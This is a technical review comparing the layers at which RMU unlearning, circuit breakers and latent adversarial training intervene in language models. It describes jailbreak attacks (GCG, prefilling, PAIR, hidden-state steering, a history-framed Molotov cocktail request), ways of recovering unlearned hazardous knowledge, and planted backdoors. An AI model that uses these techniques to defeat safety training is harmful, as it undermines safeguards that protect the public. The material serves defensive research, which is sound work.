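# Choice of intervention layers in representation-level jailbreak defenses and unlearning

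## Layers, the residual stream and what it means to intervene at a layer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other inputs that draw out the harmful answer. Machine unlearning instead tries to prevent harmful answers by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, so that a jailbreak can't draw it out.

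Much of this training scores only the model's output text. Representation-level methods also act on the model's internal states, and three papers describe well-known versions. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduces circuit breakers, which turn the internal states on harmful text away from their original direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) tests a form of latent adversarial training (LAT), which teaches the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal states. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduces Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the states on hazardous topics toward a fixed random vector.

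Each method acts at a few chosen layers, out of 32 in the open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters used in most of the experiments. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had been used to remove. One possible reason is that the training changed too few layers, or the wrong ones.

### How one layer changes the stream

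A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token into a vector called the embedding and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

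Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. The running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Inside $F_\ell$, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

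Written out for a model with layers 0 to 31, the final state is a plain sum:

$$h_{32} = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{31}(h_{31})$$

Suppose training changes the weights of layer 7, so that its output on some text shifts by a vector $\delta$. The state entering layer 8 is then $h_8 + \delta$. Layer 8 computes $F_8(h_8 + \delta)$, which in general differs from $F_8(h_8)$, so layer 9 receives both the shift and the changed output of layer 8. The effect continues in this way up to layer 31, even though no weights above layer 7 have changed. Attention also spreads it to later token positions, which draw on the altered ones from layer 8 onward.

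On the same text, the embedding and the outputs of layers 0 to 6 are unchanged and remain in the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that information, once added, persists in its subspace unless a later layer actively deletes it. A much later layer can therefore use what layer 3 wrote, whatever layer 7 did in between, provided that $\delta$ does not obscure it.

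That proviso matters because each layer normalizes its input before using it, so a very large $\delta$ shrinks the share of everything older. RMU relies on something like this. Li and colleagues report that larger activations in earlier layers seem to be hard for later layers to process. A smaller shift, or one confined to a few directions, leaves later layers more room to use the older terms, since the stream has thousands of dimensions in models of this size and a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 of them. The sum is exact for any transformer of this design, but how far real models use the older terms to get around a disturbance is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues did their detailed analysis on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks.

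Since all hidden states live in the same space, a researcher can also read an intermediate one directly. The logit lens does this by passing the state through the final normalization and the output matrix, as if every later layer added zero, to guess which token the model will predict. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but often fails on other model families such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the top token may be nonsense or a copy of the input. Even if the lens shows no trace of an answer at layer 12, the answer may still be there in a form that only later layers can decode.

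### Loss layers, trained layers and perturbed layers

The phrase "applied at layer 10" can refer to the loss layer, whose hidden states the training objective measures, or to the trained layers, whose weights the optimizer can change. In latent adversarial training, it usually refers to the perturbed layers, where the adversary adds noise.

A loss on a hidden state sends gradients only to the layers that helped produce that state, so it cannot train any layer above the highest one where it is computed. The designer can choose which of the remaining layers to update. RMU computes its loss at one layer and updates that layer and the two beneath it. Circuit breakers compute theirs at layers 10 and 20 and train adapters in all layers from 0 to 20. The LAT experiments on jailbreaks perturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 but compute the loss on the model's output, so gradients can reach every layer.

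The adapters are low-rank adapters, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training. Each correction is small, but LoRA can add one in every layer.

An RMU run with its loss at layer 8 and a LAT run that perturbs layer 8 therefore do very different things. RMU updates layers 6 to 8 to scramble the output of layer 8. LAT adds noise at layer 8 and lets the optimizer change any trainable weights to compensate. Experiments that vary the layer can also change which weights are trained. Moving RMU's loss layer moves the layers it updates, and if a method trains every layer below its loss, raising the loss layer adds more trained layers. If such a method scores better at layer 20 than at layer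 10, the improvement could be due to the depth of the loss or to the extra trained weights.

### What counts as success

The easiest check is to run the model on ordinary tests, without an attack. For unlearning, these are usually WMDP and MMLU. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and another version of the paper gives the number as 4,157. Random guessing scores 25%, so an unlearned model should score close to that. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and unlearning should leave the model's score on it unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both tests to compare a new method with RMU.

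RMU does well by this standard. Li and colleagues used it on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU trains on documents (the forget set), and the test questions were written separately, so the drop reflects more than a failure to recite the training text. But the score is based on the model's final output, and a model can score near chance while its hidden states still contain the answer.

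Robustness to attacks that leave the weights unchanged is a separate matter. The attacker may rephrase the request, start the model's reply for it (prefilling), or run an automated search for a string of tokens that breaks the refusal. The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Researchers commonly test jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks with a classifier that labels the replies. The attack success rate is the share of requests with which the model complies. Li and colleagues ran GCG against RMU on the larger model Yi-34B. GCG had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, though it succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the test used only one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

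Someone who holds the weights can do far more. They can train the model further until the knowledge comes back (relearning), or find a direction in the hidden states that the defense depends on and project it out (directional ablation). Directional ablation can be done while the model runs, without changing the stored weights, but it still requires access to them. Łucki and colleagues recovered most hazardous capabilities from RMU models by removing specific directions, and also by fine-tuning on just 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous topics.

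Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always unlearn just before deployment. That defense is not available for open-weight models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which unlearning should ideally hold up against extraction attacks, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning. The layer that gives the best WMDP score is not necessarily the best layer for meeting any of these requirements.

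### One stage or many

Intervening at a few layers makes sense if harmful computation has to pass through a stage that those layers control. This assumption can be called the bottleneck hypothesis. Along similar lines, Zou and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training leaves "harmful states" inside the model, which an attacker can still reach by bypassing the refusal. They argue that different attacks reach the same states, so a defense that breaks those states should also stop new attacks.

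*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for a stage of this kind. It uses TOFU, a test with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can train a comparison model that was never trained on the facts to be forgotten. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on everything and another, the oracle, on everything except the forget set. They then ran the oracle on questions from the forget set and replaced its hidden state, at one layer and one token position, with the state from the fully trained copy. The oracle's accuracy on the answer tokens rose from 0.61 to 1.00.

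A transplant at the very last layer would succeed almost by construction, which makes the perfect score less striking. The more important result is that many transplants succeeded at much earlier layers. In those cases, the fully trained copy already represented the answer by some middle layer, and the remaining layers only had to convert it into output. But the depth at which this happened varied widely between inputs, so even if each answer has such a stage, there may be no single layer that matches it for every input.

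Under the rival view, the distributed hypothesis, the harmful computation is spread across layers. Layers that training did not change can then carry the knowledge past the damage or rebuild it from what remains in the residual stream. Li and colleagues themselves write that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning seems to leave a model's abilities in place and put a wrapper around them. That work is about fine-tuning in general, so it supports the distributed view only indirectly.

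A defense may also fail because its training data was too narrow, rather than because of the layers chosen. Zou and colleagues split their data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Attack success was low in the category a model was trained on, and in other categories it depended largely on how similar the test was to the training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The experiment varied the data, so gaps in coverage are enough to cause failures that might otherwise be blamed on the choice of layers. Their work also focused on single-turn conversations, which could explain any later success of attacks that use long conversations.

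| Evidence | Bottleneck | Distributed | Narrow training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sweeps | Robustness peaks at particular layers; adding others brings little | No single layer does well; more layers, or a wider spread, help | Moving the layer does little for unfamiliar inputs; adding data helps at the same layers |
| Attacks on fixed weights | Mostly fail, whatever their form, once the stage is blocked | Can succeed while the states at the loss layer stay disrupted | Succeed on inputs unlike the training set, where the defense never triggers |
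| Relearning | Slow if training destroyed the stage, quick if it only displaced the states there | Quick, since untouched layers still hold most of the knowledge | Quickest for topics that the forget set covered thinly |

The data explanation is compatible with a bottleneck, because a defense at the right layer can still fail on an input it was not trained to recognize. Telling the explanations apart requires examining the hidden states during a successful attack. If the states at the loss layer match those of the undefended model, the defense did not trigger, and more training data might fix it. If they are thoroughly disrupted and the model still produces the harmful answer, the computation has bypassed that layer.

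Relearning is harder to interpret. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the result of Łucki and colleagues means that the knowledge was still in the weights, but it does not show where. The untouched layers may have held the knowledge all along, or the three altered layers may have added a simple displacement that a little training undid. A sharper test would freeze everything up to the loss layer and retrain only the layers above it on unrelated text. If the model could then answer virology questions, enough of the knowledge must have survived in the disrupted states or in the later layers.

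## The original methods and the layers they chose

RMU and an early form of latent adversarial training (LAT) both appeared in March 2024. Circuit breakers and a version of LAT aimed at jailbreaks followed that summer. The papers describe their training losses in full but explain their choice of layers much more briefly, mostly as the result of tuning. Each group reported its scores below in 2024, before other researchers tried stronger attacks on the same kinds of model.

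### RMU

RMU trains on a forget set and a retain set. For the forget set, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP biology questions and passages about hacking from GitHub. For the retain set, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered ordinary biology and computer science texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because training on closely related text risked restoring the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

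Training starts from two identical copies of the model and freezes one of them as a reference. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ in the copy of the model being trained, taken at the loss layer, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target $c\mathbf{u}$. The loss is therefore the average squared distance between the hidden states and this target, which is the same for every token of every hazardous document.

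If this loss reached zero, the states at that layer would hold no information about the text's content, and later layers could not recover any because they take their input only from those states. In practice the loss does not reach zero, because the trained layers would have to cancel exactly everything that the embedding and the layers below them had added. How much hazardous knowledge a later layer can still use depends on what the trained layers fail to cancel.

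Li and colleagues draw each entry of the target direction $\mathbf{u}$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then scale the vector to length 1, so every entry is positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn this way nearly always have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while vectors with random signs would be almost orthogonal. Different RMU runs therefore push hidden states in broadly the same direction. CUT, an earlier version of the method, instead used a direction derived from keywords for the hazardous topic.

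The retain loss keeps the states on harmless text where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Sheshadri and colleagues, who later reused the method on Zephyr-7B, give the original settings for that model as $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. The retain term has a large weight, but it starts at zero because the two copies of the model begin identical, and it grows only as training changes the model's activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues alternate between biosecurity and cybersecurity updates to remove both kinds of knowledge at once.

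Li and colleagues found that computing the loss at one layer $\ell$ and training three layers was enough in practice, which saves memory on larger models. They update only the feed-forward weights in these three layers because they believe those weights store the model's knowledge. To choose $\ell$, they searched from the third layer, the lowest with two layers beneath it, up to the last. They chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and for Mixtral, a larger model with 32 layers, and layer 15 for Yi-34B, which has 60. In all three models, the loss is computed on the hidden state about a quarter of the way up.

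That agreement across models suggests the choice was not an accident of one search. It also fits their observation that large activations in early layers are hard for later layers to process. But their plot of the search shows WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy, so the settings that looked best did well on ordinary tests, without an attacker. The best layer also depends on $c$, because a target of length 6.5 is a larger displacement relative to short hidden states than to long ones. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* later proposed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the hidden states.

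On those ordinary tests, RMU did far better than the methods that came before it. Besides the drop in biosecurity accuracy already described, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The results on the larger models were similar:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
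| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

SCRUB did best of the three older methods on the biosecurity questions, but it only lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 43.8%, and it badly damaged the model's conversational ability. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversational answers out of 10, the SCRUB model scored 1.43, compared with 7.33 for the original model and 7.10 for RMU. The newer method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* lowered WMDP accuracy more than RMU did on both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, and its MMLU scores were slightly higher.

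RMU also removed some knowledge it should have kept, including introductory virology and computer security. The earlier version, CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the MMLU virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, although its college biology score barely changed. Li and colleagues link this to the retain set. Wikitext gives little indication of where hazardous virology ends and textbook virology begins, and moving the loss to another layer would not supply that information.

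To check for knowledge left inside the unlearned models, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a hidden state, at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. However, a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and these probes were applied to hidden states that still contained RMU's disturbance. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, instead projected a direction out of the residual stream and recovered a large proportion of the hazardous knowledge.

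### Two meanings of "layer 7"

RMU's loss at layer 7 uses that layer's output, which is the same vector as the input to layer 8. In the notation used earlier, where $h_\ell$ enters layer $\ell$, this vector is $h_8$, so it is easy to misread RMU's layer number by one.

The list of trained layers confirms this reading. If the loss were computed from $h_7$, layer 7 would receive no gradient, and including it in the list would be pointless.

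The confusion comes partly from popular libraries, which return a model's hidden states as a list that begins with the embedding. A 32-layer model therefore gives 33 entries, and entry 7 is the output of layer 6. A researcher who inspects entry 7 of an RMU model sees the changes from layers 5 and 6 but not layer 7, and may underestimate how much the method disturbs the states. Someone who attaches the loss to entry 7 while unfreezing layers 5 to 7 unknowingly trains only layers 5 and 6.

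Layer numbering also varies, with some authors counting from 1 and others counting backward from the end. An error of one layer may not matter much for a method spread over 20 layers, but for RMU it affects a third of the trained weights. Below, a loss at layer $\ell$ is computed on that layer's output unless stated otherwise.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues present circuit breakers as an extension of RMU. As in RMU, training compares the model with a frozen copy and disturbs its internal states on harmful text while keeping its states on other text close to the copy's. The two methods differ in how they disturb the states, what data they use and which layers they target.

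The harmful data, called the circuit breaker set, consists of harmful requests and harmful answers written by a language model without safety training. If the model being trained already refuses such requests, its internal states on a request may represent the refusal rather than the harm. The set for Llama-3 therefore also includes examples that keep the harmful answer and drop the request. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, some harmless requests that sound dangerous, and, for Llama-3, extra examples of proper refusals.

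The loss on harmful text, called representation rerouting, is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\text{rep}_{\text{cb}} \cdot \text{rep}_{\text{orig}}}{\|\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}\|_2\,\|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}\|_2}\right)$$

where $\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}$ is the hidden state in the frozen model and $\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}$ is the state in the model under training. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training therefore turns the state away from its old direction until the two are at right angles, and after that the loss is zero and exerts no further pressure.

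On retain data, the loss is the distance between the two states, $\mathcal{L}_r = \|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}} - \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}\|_2$. The total is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, with weights that change during training:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$. The weight on rerouting falls from about 10 to 5, while the weight on retention rises from almost 0 to 5. Training therefore first disrupts the harmful states, then repairs the damage this did elsewhere in the model. It takes 20 minutes on one GPU.

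Orthogonality is a weaker constraint than RMU's. RMU specifies the whole vector that each state should become, while rerouting puts one condition on a vector with 4,096 entries. Suppose a harmful state is $v_1 + v_2$, the sum of two orthogonal features of equal strength. The state $v_1 - v_2$ is orthogonal to it, so the loss is zero even though $v_1$ is still there at full strength. The loss allows this solution, but nothing suggests that training finds it, and the plots of hidden states in the paper show large changes in length as well as direction.

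Zou and colleagues compared several versions of the loss by their average attack success rate over six tests. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 2.5% with rerouting. It was 9.7% when they pushed each state toward a new random vector at every step, using vectors with only positive entries. Training failed when the entries centered on zero, probably because such vectors pull the states in a different direction at every step and cancel out, while positive vectors share a common direction, as RMU's do. RMU's own loss did not converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B it converged and was more robust than rerouting, with an attack success rate of 2.8% against 7.0%, but it lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for rerouting. Rerouting's cosine loss was the better compromise, and it did not require tuning a target length.

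The training data mattered about as much. Removing the examples that bypass refusal raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from 2.5% to 5.8%. Removing the refusals from the retain set lowered it from 2.5% to 0.6%, but conversation quality also dropped somewhat.

None of these comparisons varies the layers. Zou and colleagues give no reason for placing the losses at layers 10 and 20 or for ending the adapters at layer 20. They say they selected hyperparameters on HarmBench validation cases with static attacks, which are prompts prepared in advance and not optimized against the defended model. If the layers were among those hyperparameters, they were tuned against fairly weak attacks.

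Each loss can train only its own layer and the layers before it, so both losses train the adapters in layers 0 to 10, while only the loss at layer 20 trains those in layers 11 to 20. Layers 21 to 31 keep their original weights and can still turn a harmful state into a harmful answer if one reaches them intact.

A monitoring experiment by Zou and colleagues gives an indirect hint about depth. Instead of changing the model, they trained small classifiers to recognize harmful states and stop the reply. They applied the classifiers to the 16th layer of Mistral-7B and the last layer of Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, the better of two classifier designs cut average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting on the same five tests. This comparison favors the classifiers, because the attackers did not know about them. Harmful content is evidently still recognizable at the last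 layer, well above the layers that rerouting disrupts.

The headline results come from a larger set of HarmBench tests: plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack.

| Attack success rate | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
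| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Steering of hidden states | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. It remained the most successful of these attacks on Mistral-7B, even though it needs no access to the weights and produces ordinary English. The defense did little harm to general ability, and Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. However, the model refused 6.2% of a sample of real, harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

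The steering attack is the most informative about layers. It adds a direction associated with harmful requests to the output of layers "-11 through -20", counting back from the last. In a 32-layer model those are layers 12 to 21, so nearly all of the steering happens at layers that carry adapters, and most of it before the upper loss layer. Surviving the attack shows that the defense can withstand interference at the layers it trained, but does not test it against steering at layers 22 to 31, which it never trained.

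Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images, with very different settings. They computed the loss only at layer 16 and put adapters only on layers 14 to 16, a three-layer window like RMU's but higher up. They then made small changes to the pixels of images to try to make the model comply with harmful prompts. These attacks succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% against the defended one, so a narrow window can also produce a large gain. We can't tell from these results whether it works as well as the wide one, because the data, the attack and the model also changed.

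### Latent adversarial training

RMU and circuit breakers leave the model's hidden states disturbed after training, while latent adversarial training disturbs them only during training. Its "adversary" is an optimization procedure that searches for the most damaging disturbance within a size limit.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted version. They split the model at one layer, so that $f$ turns the input into a hidden state and $g$ turns that state into an output. The objective is

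$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

For each training example $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$, the inner maximization finds a perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible. It repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks $\delta_i$ back whenever it grows longer than $\epsilon$. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss with that perturbation in place.

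Casper and colleagues use perturbations to the hidden states as a stand-in for inputs that nobody has thought of, and do not expect real attackers to change those states directly. Rewording a prompt changes the hidden states at a given layer, so a model that tolerates every change up to size $\epsilon$ at that layer also tolerates every rewording whose effect is that small. Training does not guarantee this tolerance, because the search finds a bad perturbation but not always the worst one. A clever jailbreak may also move the states much further than $\epsilon$.

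They swept over candidate layers to find one that performed well both with and without attacks. For transformers they chose "a relatively early layer": layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in a DeBERTa text classifier. Their motivation for the method, that models represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden layers than in their inputs, would by itself favor a deeper layer. But an early perturbation has a different advantage. Only the layers after a perturbation process it, so perturbing layer 4 trains most of the network to cope with noise, while perturbing layer 28 trains very little of it.

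The results with Llama-2 were mixed. Casper and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of good and bad text and planted eight trojans, which are trigger words that set off a fixed nonsense reply. They then trained it further on good text alone and measured how well it forgot the bad text and the trojans. With one dataset, LAT removed the trojans better than the same kind of training with noise at the input embeddings, but with another it did worse, even though the trojans and the perturbed layer were the same. Casper and colleagues call LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and say it takes more effort to configure than ordinary adversarial training. They did not test it on jailbreaks.

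Sheshadri and colleagues took up jailbreaks with a targeted version. Their adversary steers the model toward a particular bad answer instead of just away from the right one. For a harmful request $x$, let $r$ be a harmful answer and $c$ a refusal. The adversary picks $\delta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta))\big)$$

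which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The model's weights then minimize the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged, while the perturbation remains. A further term, computed without any perturbation, preserves behavior on harmless conversations. For Llama-3 this term penalizes any difference between the model's predictions and those of the original. The adversary perturbs only the token positions of the request, since it and the model are working toward different answers.

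The adversary optimizes its perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. Each perturbation has its own limit on length, so adding a layer increases the adversary's total budget. Sheshadri and colleagues describe four evenly spaced layers as a heuristic they reached after trying other choices, including single layers, which typically did less well. To remove backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's safety training, they instead perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. This worked on all five backdoored models they tried, where standard training on the same preference data had done little. Covering the model's whole depth may therefore matter more than the exact layers, but they did not compare the two sets on the same task.

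Their Llama-3-8B results compare the full method with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer without any perturbation:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding-space training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
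| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

All rows but the last are attack success rates. AutoPrompt is a token search similar to GCG, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. The full method was at least as robust as refusal training on every test, but it scored about two and a half points lower on MMLU and took nine times the computation.

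This improvement cannot be attributed to the four layers alone, because the last column also includes embedding-space adversarial training, which applies similar perturbations to the token embeddings before layer 0. The model therefore trained with perturbations at five depths, and the Llama-3 experiment does not separate the effect of the embedding perturbations from that of the other four.

The experiments on Llama-2-7B separate the effect of LAT from that of embedding-space training. Embedding-space training without LAT reduced the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3%, and GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Perturbing the four hidden layers as well could therefore reduce the success rate of any of these attacks by at most another 4.3 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the combination was the most robust on average, so LAT seems to have helped.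 But on this model, most of the protection came from perturbing the embeddings, which involves no choice of hidden layer.

These rates also can't be compared with the ones for circuit breakers, even though both groups used Llama-3-8B, because Sheshadri and colleagues graded replies with StrongREJECT, a stricter judge of whether an attack has worked. When they graded the original model's replies with the HarmBench classifier instead, the success rate of PAIR rose from 8.9% to 54.0% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 59.6%. The ranking of their own methods stayed much the same. They also jailbroke their defended model manually, by framing a prompt as a question about 20th-century history and then asking how to make a Molotov cocktail.

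The adversary's goal matters as well as its position. On Llama-3-8B, training with untargeted perturbations gave similar or slightly weaker protection than training with targeted ones against most attacks, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Those two attacks work by getting the model to begin a compliant answer, which training against the targeted adversary teaches it to resist.

Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with RMU, which involves choosing the loss layer, the trained layers and the layer where the adversary acts. To limit the number of combinations to search, they kept RMU's loss layer and its three trained layers and varied only the adversary's layer. The layer just before the loss layer worked best. When the adversary acted one layer lower, its perturbations had to be smaller, or the unlearning failed entirely. With the loss at layer 7 and the adversary at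 layer 6, only layer 7 can learn to suppress the perturbation, since training layers 5 and 6 can only change the activations to which the perturbation is added.

### The settings side by side

For LAT, "all" in the table below means that the loss can send gradients to every layer.

| Method and model | Loss layer | Trained layers | Perturbed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5 to 7, feed-forward weights only | None |
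| RMU, Yi-34B | 15 | 13 to 15, feed-forward weights only | None |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 10 and 20 | 0 to 20, through adapters | None |
| Circuit breakers, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 16 | 14 to 16, through adapters | None |
| Untargeted LAT, Llama-2-7B | Model output | All | 4 |
| Targeted LAT for jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | Model output | All | 8, 16, 24 and 30, plus the embeddings |
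| Targeted LAT for backdoors | Model output | All | 4, 12, 20 and 28 |
| RMU with LAT, Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5 to 7, feed-forward weights only | 6 |

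## Mathematical explanations of why depth matters

The groups that designed these methods chose their layers mostly by trial and error. Huu-Tien and colleagues, who proposed Adaptive RMU, looked for a mathematical reason why RMU works at early layers but loses its effect at later ones. Their main explanation is that RMU's target vector has a fixed length while hidden states grow longer with depth, so a target that is much longer than an early hidden state can be shorter than a late one.

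### What RMU does to the output, in theory

The analysis starts from an assumption about a model on which RMU has worked. On hazardous text, the hidden state of every token at the loss layer is

$$h = c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \eta\,\mathbf{I})$$

As before, $c\mathbf{u}$ is RMU's target. The error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is small Gaussian noise, independent in each dimension and with variance $\eta$.

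Let $g$ stand for all the layers above the loss layer and $\mathbf{W}$ for the output matrix, which produces the token scores, or logits. Because $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is small, a first-order approximation gives

$$\mathbf{W}g(c\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}) \approx \mathbf{W}g(c\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{J}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $c\mathbf{u}$, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input of $g$ change its output. Multiplying Gaussian noise by a matrix produces Gaussian noise again, so the logits follow

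$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{W}g(c\mathbf{u}),\; \eta\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{W}^{\top}\big)$$

The mean is the same for every hazardous text, so the scores for a question about virology and a question about malware differ only by noise. The correct answer therefore has no advantage over the wrong ones.

To check this, Huu-Tien and colleagues had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these values were lower, which indicates that the model was less confident. They also varied less, as expected if the representations of all hazardous text end up near a single point.

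They also argue that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, because the variance of the entries of $c\mathbf{u}$ grows with $c^2$. But $\mathbf{u}$ is fixed within a run, so that variance describes differences between training runs, not between one model's answers. A larger $c$ could still change $\mathbf{J}$, but they concede that the upper layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

The noise is the least realistic part of the assumption. In a real model, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is what the trained layers failed to cancel, so it depends on the text. Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge by removing directions from the hidden states, which would be impossible if the rest of the hidden state were pure noise. The formula describes an ideal that RMU approaches, but it doesn't determine how closely RMU does so at each layer.

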